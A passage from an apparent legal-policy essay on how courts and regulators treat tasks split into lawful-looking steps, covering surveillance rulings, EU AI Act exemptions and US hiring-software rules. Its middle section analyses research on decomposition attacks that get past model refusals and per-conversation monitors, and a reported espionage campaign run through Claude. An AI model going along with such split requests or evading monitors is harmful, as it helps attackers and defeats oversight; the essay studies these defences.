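He also stressed that 335 people had been murdered in Baltimore in 2020, and warned that cities might turn to more intrusive systems, such as Chicago's network of at least 35,000 street cameras. Only five of the seven dissenters endorsed his Fourth Amendment argument, while the other two thought the court should not have reached that issue. Judges on both sides were angry. The Maryland State Bar Association's *Maybe City's Soaring Crime Rates Don't Justify Constant Aerial Surveillance After All* recounts that Judge Niemeyer called the ruling the most stunning judicial overreach he had seen in 31 years on the court.

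Wilkinson had a fair point about the thin record, but Gregory seems to have been right about what the system could do. The auditors reported that analysts had followed one vehicle over three days and listed eleven stops and the driver's meetings with other people. The majority mentioned this finding but didn't rely on it because it was not in evidence.

The ruling binds only the government. The Fourth Amendment applied to the contractor's work because the trial judge had found that the company was acting for the police. A private firm flying the same planes for a newspaper would raise no Fourth Amendment issue.

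### Two hours of phone records

Since *Carpenter* depended on a week of data, police could argue that a smaller amount was free of constitutional limits. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. A man had robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019 while apparently talking on his phone, and officers got a warrant requiring Google to identify the phones that had been within 150 metres around that time.

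The warrant divided the identification between software and people. Google first supplied location records without names for 19 users. The officers chose nine, and Google sent two hours of movements for each, still without names. The officers then chose three, and Google named them, including Okello Chatrie.

A Fourth Circuit panel had earlier held that there was no search, because two hours showed only an "individual trip viewed in isolation". The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reproduces the passage, which cites *Beautiful Struggle* for the contrast with long-term tracking. Justice Kagan, writing for the Supreme Court majority, said that the length doesn't matter, because even two hours can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and a two-hour limit hardly restricts police who can pick any two hours from a complete record.

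She also saw that a time limit would encourage officers to split their requests. She asked whether, if six hours were allowed, an officer could request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., and whether state and federal investigators would get six hours each. A court that sets a threshold must decide which requests to add together, and the majority avoided that problem by not setting one.

| | *Carpenter* (2018) | *Beautiful Struggle* (2021) | *Chatrie* (2026) |
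|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Phone company's mast records | Aerial photographs | Google's location records |
| People covered | One known suspect | Everyone outdoors in most of Baltimore | Every recorded user near the crime |
| Precision | An area of ⅛ to 4 square miles | One pixel per person | About 20 metres |
| Frequency | 101 points a day on average | One picture a second | About every two minutes |
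| Period | Seven days | Up to 45 days, often in tracks of a few hours | Two hours |
| Where the name came from | Police already had it | Analysts and police could deduce it | Google, at the last step |
| Was it a search? | Yes, 5–4 | Yes, 8–7 | Yes, 6–3 |

Justice Gorsuch cast the sixth vote in *Chatrie* and wanted to ask whether the records were Chatrie's own property. Justice Alito, dissenting, would have kept *Carpenter*'s seven-day threshold and argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google.

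A search can still be lawful with a valid warrant, and the Court left it to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether this warrant was valid at each of its three steps. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought the second and third steps clearly failed because the officers chose whom to look at more closely without a magistrate's approval. The officers had first asked for everything on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

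The law firm Stevens & Lee suggests in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* that the decision may end the "mosaic theory", the idea that many small pieces of data can together amount to a search when no single piece would. That seems right for phone location records, because a court need not add up the pieces if each is a search by itself. But Kagan distinguished an older case about following a car partly because the car had stayed on public roads, whereas phone records can show where people are indoors. Baltimore's planes recorded only what happened outdoors. A single aerial picture of a street is probably still not a search, so anyone challenging a programme like Baltimore's would still need to argue that the pictures together reveal more than each does alone.

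### What has to connect the steps

Any two lawful acts can look suspicious together, so a court needs a reason to treat them as one. Some rules provide that reason by setting a **threshold**, like the bank's daily total. The court then adds up everything of the same kind within a set period, regardless of the person's intent. This works for amounts of money and numbers of searches, but not for a split system whose steps are of different kinds, because a face template and a typed name can't be added together.

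**Intent** can join steps of different kinds, as it did in the case of the woman who gave away her shares. It is also the hardest of the three to prove against a company, because the company may have had several reasons for a design.

The third possibility is a **foreseeable end**. The Baltimore photographs and the gun kits both had an obvious next step, and the judges considered that step before anyone had taken it. This approach requires no proof of intent, but it can cover too much, because someone will foreseeably use almost any camera to identify a person. *VanDerStok* limits the idea to kits that a buyer can readily finish, and *Beautiful Struggle* concerned a system whose stated goal was to identify suspects and witnesses.

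In *Aggregation and Law* (2012), Ariel Porat and Eric Posner distinguish two things a court might add together: doubtful facts, and wrongs that are each too slight to justify a remedy. To illustrate the first, suppose a regulator has two independent complaints that a firm illegally named a stranger, each 40% likely to be true. The chance that at least one is true is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 64%. A court that requires each claim to be more likely than not will reject both, although the firm has probably broken the rule at least once. Employment law already adds up slight wrongs when it treats a long run of insulting remarks as harassment, even if no single remark would be enough.

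The 64% figure assumes that the complaints are independent. If both rest on the same unreliable log file, the second adds almost nothing, and the chance stays close to 40%. Complaints about a split system will often share a source because they concern the same software, so an auditor should check where each piece of evidence came from before combining them. Adding up slight wrongs has a different difficulty, because a court must first accept that each step was slightly wrong, and a step such as grouping a user's photographs may not be wrong at all.

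### Fair notice

The main objection to aggregation is that people can't obey a rule they don't know about. A company may find that each step is legal, then learn years later that a judge has treated the steps together as one unlawful act. The majority in *Ratzlaf* gave this as a second reason for its decision, saying that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour because people deserve fair warning. Justice Kavanaugh raised a similar concern in *VanDerStok* about sellers who don't realise that their kits count as guns.

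The objection is weakest against someone who split the steps to avoid the rule, since that person must have known about the rule and roughly what it was for. Under a law modelled on the structuring ban, the Veritone chief executive's remark about not being allowed to track faces would be strong evidence of intent to avoid the rule.

The objection that people lack fair notice is much stronger when a foreseeable end is what connects the steps, because two people can honestly disagree about what is foreseeable. Fifteen judges studied the Baltimore programme and split almost evenly, so the police could not have been certain in advance how the court would rule. But the activists asked for an order to stop using the data, which didn't require punishing anyone for having collected it. In *Chatrie*, the trial judge found the warrant unconstitutional but still let prosecutors use the evidence, because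 the officers had reasonably relied on the warrant.

A regulator can do the same by ordering a company to change a split system and fining it only if it carries on afterwards or had set out to avoid the rule. This spares a company a fine the first time it uses an arrangement that nobody had ruled on. The people it identified in the meantime are not compensated, and a company that redesigns its product every year may avoid a fine several times.

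## What a model provider can detect when a harmful task is divided

A court can treat several lawful steps as one act only if somebody has noticed that they belong together. When a user splits a harmful task into many requests to an AI model, the company that runs the model (the provider) may be the only outsider that sees more than one of them. Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and some also run a monitor, a second program that checks conversations for misuse. The model and the monitor usually judge one conversation at a time, so they are unlikely to catch a harmful task split into conversations that each look harmless.

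Researchers use the term task decomposition for dividing a task into smaller ones, getting them done separately and combining the results. People also do most ordinary work this way, so a provider can't simply forbid it.

### Tests of one model at a time

Developers usually test each model for misuse on its own before they release it. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) argue that this is inadequate because someone can misuse a combination of models that are each safe alone. They paired strong models that refuse harmful requests with weaker ones that rarely refuse but often can't do the work.

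One experiment used 300 programming tasks, each requiring working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, completed none of them alone. Llama 2 70B, which anyone can download, completed at most about 3%. Together, the two models completed 43%.

That was the widest gap in the experiment. Mistral 7B, a smaller downloadable model, rose from 24% alone to 50% with Claude's help, while Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%. An AI model wrote the tasks and another judged the results, so the exact rates are less reliable than the general pattern.

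Claude 3 Opus did nothing wrong in the successful runs, since it answered only harmless requests. Better refusal training would not have helped unless Anthropic was willing to have the model refuse ordinary programming work. In a 2025 conference paper, Jones and colleagues call for developers to test combinations of models and to keep testing after release, because every new model creates new combinations. No provider can test them all, but each can reasonably test its own model alongside the best models that anyone can download at the time.

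### Whole tasks and divided tasks

Later researchers built tests specifically for divided tasks. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wanted questions that weak models can't answer and strong models refuse to answer. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept those that several strong models agreed on, Claude refused, and weak models usually got wrong. Only 50 multiple-choice biology questions remained. The researchers called their method Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses.

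*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested agents, which are models that can operate other software. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 tasks covering eight kinds of harm, including financial crime and tampering with audit records. Seven agents attempted each task whole and then in parts, with no memory of the conversation from one part to the next.

| Test and model | Measure | Whole | Divided |
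|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions: GPT-5 | Correct answers | 1.3% | 50.6% |
| Biology questions: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correct answers | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| Biology questions: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct answers | 64.7% | 82.0% |
| DecompBench: six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | Tasks refused | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| DecompBench: the same six agents | Tasks fully completed | 2.8% at most | 42.7–68.3% |
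| DecompBench: Qwen3-Coder-30B | Tasks refused | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| DecompBench: Qwen3-Coder-30B | Tasks fully completed | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Dividing the task made the most difference with the models that refused most often. Gemini 2.5 Pro already answered most of the biology questions when asked directly, so there was less to gain. On harmless questions, dividing the task made the answers worse, which suggests the gains came from getting past refusals.

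The GPT-5 result looks more dramatic than it is. GPT-5's 1.3% reflects refusals, whereas random guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options would score 25%. The weak model scored close to random guessing, so a fair estimate of what GPT-5 added starts from that level. Brown and colleagues also had no answer key written by experts, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the one that strong models had agreed on.

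DecompBench is closer to real work, because an agent succeeds only by changing files, databases and messages correctly. When agents failed at divided tasks, 68% to 97% of the failures came from their own mistakes, and the rest involved refusals. A weak model with its safety training removed never refused, but it also completed no tasks, so the strong models' abilities mattered.

When Kothamasu and colleagues showed the parts individually to three safety filters, the filters labelled about 97% of them harmless, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed. The low refusal rates are therefore weak evidence of carelessness by the providers, because an agent that refused such parts would be refusing normal office work. The agents also had no memory of the earlier parts, although their changes stayed in the computer systems they were working on. In a real company, whoever runs those systems might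 be better placed than the model provider to notice what was happening.

Nearly half of the DecompBench tasks involve audit tampering or financial crime, and all are in English. The researchers ran the strongest models only once and left defences for later work. They also acknowledge that real attackers may behave differently.

### When a person combines the results

Most of these studies automate the combining step, so they give only indirect evidence about a split system in which a person does it. In the biology test, for example, a weak model combined the answers. Jones and colleagues mainly studied attackers who need automation because, they explain, someone who could already do the whole task would gain nothing from the models.

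A person might do better or worse than the software in these experiments, so the success rates above are not upper or lower bounds for systems that use people.

In both cases, the provider receives requests that look harmless, and it may never see anyone combine the answers.

### Monitoring with a memory

Stateful monitoring means judging a request in light of earlier ones. Brown and colleagues compared it with ordinary monitoring using AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

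A standard safety filter scored 0.60 on the separate parts of divided tasks, and training it on similar examples raised this to 0.76. The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model read them together. With a large model, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but with a small one only from 0.76 to 0.79. A provider therefore needs both a record of the user's past requests and a model capable of interpreting it. False alarms still increased sharply when harmful requests were a small share of what a user sent.

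This design assumes that the provider can trace every request to one user. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to do without that assumption in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Their monitor converts each conversation into a list of numbers and groups it with similar ones, whichever accounts they came from. It also gives each conversation a suspicion score. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads its most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to block the latest request.

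The researchers mixed simulated cyberattacks with 100 times as many harmless conversations. Their stateful monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused a request in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same rate of false refusals caught 55%. When harmless conversations outnumbered attacks by only ten to one, the stateful monitor caught between 81% and 87% but made more false refusals. A large provider has far more harmless traffic than either test, so it would probably benefit less.

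Judging by these figures, memory is useful, but about a third of the attacks still received no refusal. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor doesn't solve the problem.

### False blocks, privacy and records

In a test with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false refusal rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 harmless conversations. Even if the monitor had blocked every harmful conversation, about 60% of those it blocked would still have been harmless. At the same rate, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of them.

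Wrongly refusing a request is usually just annoying, but wrongly suspending an account can stop a small company from working. Providers should therefore need stronger evidence to suspend someone than to refuse a request. The innocent people they flag will probably include many security testers and biologists, whose ordinary work can look like misuse.

Privacy is a more serious problem than speed, because a monitor with a memory has to store some of what people typed. The 2026 monitor caused negligible extra delay for about 99% of traffic.

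Removing names from the records may not protect people much. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) tested the European Commission's measures for anonymising Google search data, which EU law requires Google to share with competitors. About 44% of the records were unique. The researchers linked records to LinkedIn profiles and to other searches by the same person, and built detailed profiles and histories of people's movements. Chatbot conversations are often longer and more personal than searches, so they could be even easier to trace.

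A provider can reduce the risk by keeping less data, as in the design that stores at most 30 requests per user, but an investigator can't later recover a deleted request. A provider also has to keep enough to justify its decisions. If it suspends someone because twelve conversations looked suspicious together, it should record which twelve so that others can check whether it was right.

Request histories also help less when the provider can't tell whose they are. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026) finds that a defence needs memory of earlier requests, but that a user's requests may reach the service through identities it can't connect.

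Even without linked accounts, similar requests may reveal a campaign. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines campaigns in which many accounts together copy a model's abilities. A provider that sees only the requests can detect such a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users. Students working on the same assignment, for example, may look coordinated. Measuring how coordinated ordinary users look requires the provider's real logs, so a regulator needs that measurement from the provider to work out what it should have noticed.

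### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that divided its work between Claude and people. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

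Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

Those approvals were brief, but people still chose the targets, decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and approved what to steal. The operators were responsible for the attack even if Claude did nearly all the work, so each side's share of the work is a poor measure of responsibility.

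Each task looked legitimate by itself, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The case shows that a provider can connect the parts of a divided task, though Anthropic apparently did so only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. It is weaker evidence about work that people do mostly by hand, because Claude was sending thousands of requests at the operation's peak, several every second.

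Outsiders can't check much of this account. It doesn't name the victims or list technical indicators, such as server addresses, that other security teams could use to look for the same attackers. Anthropic says it based the percentages on the pace, volume and pattern of activity, but it doesn't show the calculation. It could see only what happened on Claude, so it may have missed work that people did elsewhere. The company also had a commercial interest in presenting Claude as useful for cyber defence, although it admitted that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up.

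### Similar cases in 2026

Anthropic has since reported that criminals and lone activists are working in much the same way. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the work while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, including at least 300 false stories. Claude also wrote 1,500 descriptions of pictures to accompany the stories. Claude can't generate images, so Anthropic thinks the operator probably took the descriptions to other companies' models. Those companies would have seen the requests for pictures but not the false stories, much as Jones and colleagues had warned.

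On a much larger scale, Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, with a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The claim deserves some caution because Anthropic is accusing a competitor and relying on its own logs. But if the accusation is right, a provider can sometimes link accounts whose owners are trying to look unrelated. Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to trace accounts to an organisation, and may require users it suspects to prove their identity.

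These are only the cases that Anthropic caught. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the September report gives technical indicators but no overall figures for misuse. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from that number without knowing how many accounts Anthropic missed.

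### What a provider could see, link and act on

It is fair to judge a provider by what it could see and link, and what it could then do. Suppose a user gets a stranger's name from a face search engine and asks a chatbot about that person. The chatbot's provider sees an ordinary question about a named individual but can't see the face search, so blaming it for the identification would be unreasonable.

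| Where the parts of the task go | What the provider could link | What it can fairly be held to |
|---|---|---|
| One account | All of them, if it keeps a history | Checking patterns as well as single requests |
| Several accounts with signs of a common owner | Often most of them | Investigating strong signs and acting on all the accounts |
| Accounts with no visible connection | Perhaps some, if the requests are similar | Reasonable monitoring, but not catching every case |
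| Several providers | Only its own part, unless the others share information | Acting on credible warnings and passing on its own |
| A person working away from the model | Nothing beyond the requests it received | Whatever those requests revealed |

A provider's duty to look for misuse should grow once it has a specific reason for suspicion. Anthropic reports that in an election-manipulation case in Malaysia, Claude refused some requests after identifying a document as material for political defamation. Such a refusal gives the provider good reason to examine the rest of the account. A provider that fails to do so may not be legally liable, since knowing about misuse is often not enough under the American decisions on helping others break the law.

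It is better to judge a provider by which requests a similar provider could have linked using reasonable records than by which ones it actually linked, since the second test would reward providers that kept no records. How much record-keeping is reasonable should depend on the danger. A risk of helping someone make a biological weapon justifies keeping more of people's conversations than a risk of helping someone cheat in an exam.

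An auditor can test the monitoring much as they would test human reviewers of face matches. The provider can run agreed test tasks, some whole and some divided, through accounts it controls and count how many its monitor catches. It should also have people review a sample of the real customers the monitor blocked over the same period, because a monitor can catch every test task by blocking far too many people.

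## Writing a rule that still applies when the work is divided

Like a monitor, a rule can fail by catching many harmless products along with every split system. Legislators and regulators in San Francisco, New York, Colorado, California and the EU have written rules for systems in which software does part of a job and people do the rest. The rules differ in how much software must contribute before they apply, and in whether anyone must keep records for systems they don't cover.

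### San Francisco's ban on assisted identification

In May 2019, San Francisco banned its own departments from using face recognition. The City and County of San Francisco (2019) defines the technology as an "automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying an individual" by their face, so the definition still covers a system when a person is added to it. The New Orleans police's draft policy uses almost the same words and has the same effect.

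The word "assists" keeps a system within the definition even if it never produces a name. If software cuts a million photographs to ten and a detective picks one, the ban applies. A vendor can't avoid the ban by calling its product an aid to human judgement, because the definition covers such aids.

Like the 2020 New Orleans ban, the ordinance also covers the results. A department may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information obtained from it. But the current text limits both parts of the ban to technology "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". If that phrase describes where the search runs, the ban does not stop a neighbouring county from running one on its own computers and emailing the name to San Francisco, but if it describes where the officer receives the name, the ban covers a result that reaches a city phone.

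Other parts of the ordinance favour the reading that covers the city phone. One exempts information that a department receives by accident, provided the department did not "request or solicit" it. Another lets departments use what outsiders gather through surveillance "except as restricted by" the ban. Neither provision would have much purpose if the ban never covered outside searches. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) cited the ban and the exemption when it reported its "requests for use of Face Recognition Technology" to the city's legislators, so it at least thought the ordinance required it to report requests. A drafter could still remove the doubt by adding "whoever runs it".

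A department that relies on the exemption for accidental receipt must disclose what it received when it files its annual surveillance report. That makes it harder to present a regular supply of names as accidental.

Departments also need approval from the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, before making even an oral agreement under which an outsider "regularly provides" them with information from surveillance technology. Under a similar rule in New Orleans, the police would have needed the council's approval before starting their arrangement with Project NOLA, whether or not an alert counted as a request.

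The ban binds only city departments, so a shop can still use face recognition, and the district attorney and sheriff can claim an exemption for investigations. It also covers only faces. Software such as Veritone Track, which follows people by clothing and build, would probably still need the Board's approval as surveillance technology. But since voters passed Proposition E in 2024, the police can use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for it.

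### The AI Act's "limited short delays"

The EU's AI Act bans most police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, which means identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features as they pass. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists three narrow exceptions. The Act treats searches of earlier recordings separately, as Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains. That suggests police could easily avoid the ban by recording the crowd and searching the recording a little later.

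Article 3(42) defines identification as real-time if the capture of the data, the comparison and the identification "all occur without a significant delay", and this includes "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention". The European Commission's *Recital 17* page adds that there should be no scope for avoiding the rules "by providing for minor delays". So an officer who spends thirty seconds confirming each match is still identifying people in real time.

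Legislators included short delays to prevent circumvention, but nobody has to prove that the police delayed for that purpose. A slow network and a deliberate five-minute buffer are therefore treated the same. The American ban on splitting cash deposits, by contrast, applies only to people who meant to avoid having them reported.

The Act does not define a "significant" delay. A sensible measure would be whether the person is likely to have left, since live identification is dangerous mainly because police can act on it at once. A ten-minute delay would then be significant at a station barrier, where people pass straight through, but not at a football match, where most stay until the end.

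The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026. The Act's duties for later searches start in December 2027. Until then, a police force that waits long enough to search avoids the ban and has no specific duties under the Act, although data protection law still applies.

A clause like this works best against an evasion its drafters already have in mind. Section 271(f) of the US Patent Act, which Congress passed after a company shipped its machines abroad in parts, has the same limit. Article 3(42) won't help if police find a way around the ban that doesn't involve timing.

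### The AI Act's exemption for minor tasks

Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. A system intended for one of them is normally "high-risk", and its provider must manage its risks, document its design and assess whether it conforms to the Act before selling it. Article 6(3) exempts systems that meet one of four conditions and do not pose a significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

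The European Commission published draft guidelines on these conditions in May 2026. The table gives the operative words of each condition, with examples from the draft as reported in Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) and Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

| Condition | What fits | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| "a narrow procedural task" | Sorting documents into set categories, finding duplicates, or putting the contents of CVs into a database | Scoring or ranking documents, or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" |
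| "to improve the result of a previously completed human activity" | Refining a promotion review that a manager has written | Proposing a materially different result |
| "to detect decision-making patterns or deviations" from earlier patterns | Showing that a recruiter's finished decisions differ from past ones | Replacing or influencing those decisions without proper human review |
| "a preparatory task to an assessment" | Indexing, searching or linking files | Recommending what to do in a particular case |

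A small difference in what the software does can determine whether the exemption applies. Software that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications performs a narrow procedural task. If the recruiter provides only a rough idea of the job and the software works out the qualifications, it has helped decide who can apply, and the exemption no longer applies.

Data Protection Report explains that, on the Commission's reading, a provider that meets one of the four conditions doesn't need to show separately that its system is low-risk. But there seems to be no general exemption for a harmless system that meets none of them. This makes the exemption easier to check, though it excludes some harmless products that its drafters didn't anticipate.

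**Profiling**, the automatic evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, such as their reliability or performance at work, removes the exemption. An Annex III system that does this "shall always be considered to be high-risk". The software that compares recruiters' decisions with past ones can be exempt, but it becomes high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A provider can't keep the exemption by describing profiling as preparation for a human decision. This limit is useful because a profile often determines most of the decision before the person sees it.

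The exemption would be easy to abuse if a provider could divide a hiring system into small programs and claim the exemption for each. Suppose one program extracts the dates from CVs, another finds gaps between jobs, and a third lists the applicants by the length of their gaps. The first two could seem procedural, but together the three rank people. According to Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, the draft guidelines treat connected systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. Slaughter and May's *A Look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act Guidelines* explains that this is meant to prevent circumvention through "strategic system design". A part can stay outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable, is strictly procedural or preparatory, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

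That deals with work divided among programs. For work divided between a program and a person, the draft is blunter, and treats a high-risk system as high-risk even when people are involved in the decision. Classification depends on what the system is for, and a recruiter who checks its ranking doesn't change that. What she does may still be evidence that the software only does preparatory work for her, but a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification simply by requiring someone to approve the output.

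A rule based on a tool's purpose also has a weakness, because the provider describes that purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. A customer who repurposes an ordinary tool for a high-risk use can also take on the provider's duties, so someone may still be accountable when a customer combines two harmless products.

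All this is a draft, and even the final version would not bind a court, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Slaughter and May still finds it unclear how the exemption will work in practice.

Companies now have more time to find out. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, and now start on December 2, 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, have moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The dates moved partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies had published only one by October 2026.

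### Thresholds in New York, Colorado and California

Whether an American rule on automated decisions applies usually depends on how much the software contributes to the decision. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers hiring and promotion tools. An employer that uses one must commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify applicants.

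The city council wrote the law to cover software used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under rules from the city's consumer protection department, a tool meets that description only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement.

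The test about weight can produce odd results. If an employer gives a software score 21% of the weight and four other criteria 19.75% each, the law covers the tool. If the score and an interview each get 50%, the score has more than twice as much weight as in the first case, but the law doesn't cover the tool unless the employer also uses the score to overrule the interviewer. A fixed minimum share would have avoided this, although employers could still argue about how much weight a recruiter actually gives the score.

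Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law applies to technology that processes personal data and "materially influence[s]" a consequential decision, according to the law firm blog Byte Back (2026). This means playing a meaningful role in the decision, according to the National Law Review (2026). The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then (Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026), but a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

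The California Privacy Protection Agency set a much higher threshold in its rules, which companies already using the covered technology must follow from January 1, 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, meaning that it makes decisions without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The clicker agents who launched debt collectors' calls would fail this test because they had no authority to skip a number.

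California's employment regulations are broader. Since October 2025, they have applied the state's anti-discrimination rules to any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit "or facilitates human decision making" about one.

Suppose software scores 500 applicants for one job. In the table's third column, the recruiter opens only the 20 highest-scoring files. In the last column, she reads all 500 properly and gives the score the same weight as experience and a written test.

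| Rule | Operative words | Only 20 files opened | All 500 files read |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | "substantially assist or replace" | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado | "materially influence" | Covered | Probably covered |
| California privacy rules | "replace" or "substantially replace" | Covered | Not covered, if she can change the result |
| California employment regulations | "makes a decision or facilitates" one | Covered | Covered |
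| EU AI Act | Intended to filter applications or evaluate candidates | High-risk | High-risk |

When the recruiter opens only 20 files, the software alone rejects the other 480 people, whatever she does with the ones she reads.

California's privacy rules have the clear advantage of giving a company a reason to make human review meaningful, whereas under the AI Act careful review doesn't change a system's classification. But whether California's rules apply depends on facts inside the company, such as how long the recruiter spent on each file. The European Court of Justice avoided that difficulty in *SCHUFA* by treating the credit score itself as the decision.

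### Why silence is hard to interpret in New York

There is more evidence about Local Law 144 than about the other thresholds, and it is discouraging. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) sent 155 student investigators to look for the documents the law requires employers to publish. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

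About 95% of the employers in the study had no audit on their websites, but the study doesn't show how many of them broke the law. Some may not use software of this kind. Others may use it but have decided, rightly or wrongly, that it doesn't substantially assist their decisions. Others may be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, because the law leaves each employer to judge whether it is covered and doesn't require it to tell anyone the answer. The researchers call this "null compliance".

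Compliance could be nearly complete or very low, depending on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If one in twenty did, there should have been about 20 audit reports, so 18 would be close to full compliance. If half did, about nine in ten of the employers required to publish an audit failed to do so. Nobody can tell from the websites which is closer to the truth.

The city also missed potential violations. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the department in charge received only two complaints in the law's first two years. The department's own review of 32 companies found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

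Those 17 are not established violations, but the gap is too wide to attribute to chance. Relying on complaints was always likely to fail, because applicants can't tell from a rejection email whether a score outweighed the interview.

A narrow rule is easier to avoid when employers don't have to report that they consider themselves exempt. A borderline employer has a reason to decide that it isn't covered, and the regulator has no record to check that decision against. The AI Act handles this better. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must write down which condition its system meets and why, explain why the system doesn't perform profiling, and register it in an EU database. The provider can still be wrong, but the regulator at least has a list of the companies that claimed the exemption.

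New York could do something similar without extending its law to any more tools. It could require employers that use scoring software in hiring to file a page naming the software and explaining why they think the law does or doesn't apply. A false statement in that filing would be much easier to prove than a wrong opinion about the law that the employer never wrote down.

### Duties that apply whoever finishes the work

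A duty to keep records can apply to the whole process, whether a person or a program performs the last step. For example, Article 12(3) of the AI Act will require remote biometric identification systems to log when they were used, which database was searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. An investigator can then see both the software's part and the person's part in the same log. A log of only the software's output wouldn't show how someone came to be identified.

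**Contract terms** can connect companies that each hold part of the record. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs in order to comply. San Francisco's approval rule for outside data applies to the customer. Both kinds of rule make it harder for a company to claim it didn't know what its partner was doing. But if both companies want to avoid scrutiny, a contract between them won't achieve much unless a regulator can read it.

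An audit should also cover both the software's part of the work and the people's. New York's bias audit compares how often a tool selects or gives high scores to people of different sexes and ethnic groups. It doesn't examine what recruiters do afterwards, so it would miss an unfair decision that followed a fair score, or a recruiter's correction of a biased one. A better audit would trace a random sample of, say, fifty rejected applications back through every step. With face recognition, the auditor could start with the people whom guards turned away and find out how each one's name or photograph got on the list.

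These duties cost money, and legislators may abandon them for that reason. Colorado's new law eliminates many of the 2024 Act's procedural obligations, including impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It focuses instead on informing people, especially after an "adverse outcome", which Skadden describes as a decision that materially reduces access to an opportunity or service, or worsens its terms. Someone who loses a job or a loan should therefore learn more than before, but a regulator looking for a pattern across thousands of decisions may have less evidence.

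### The case for narrower rules

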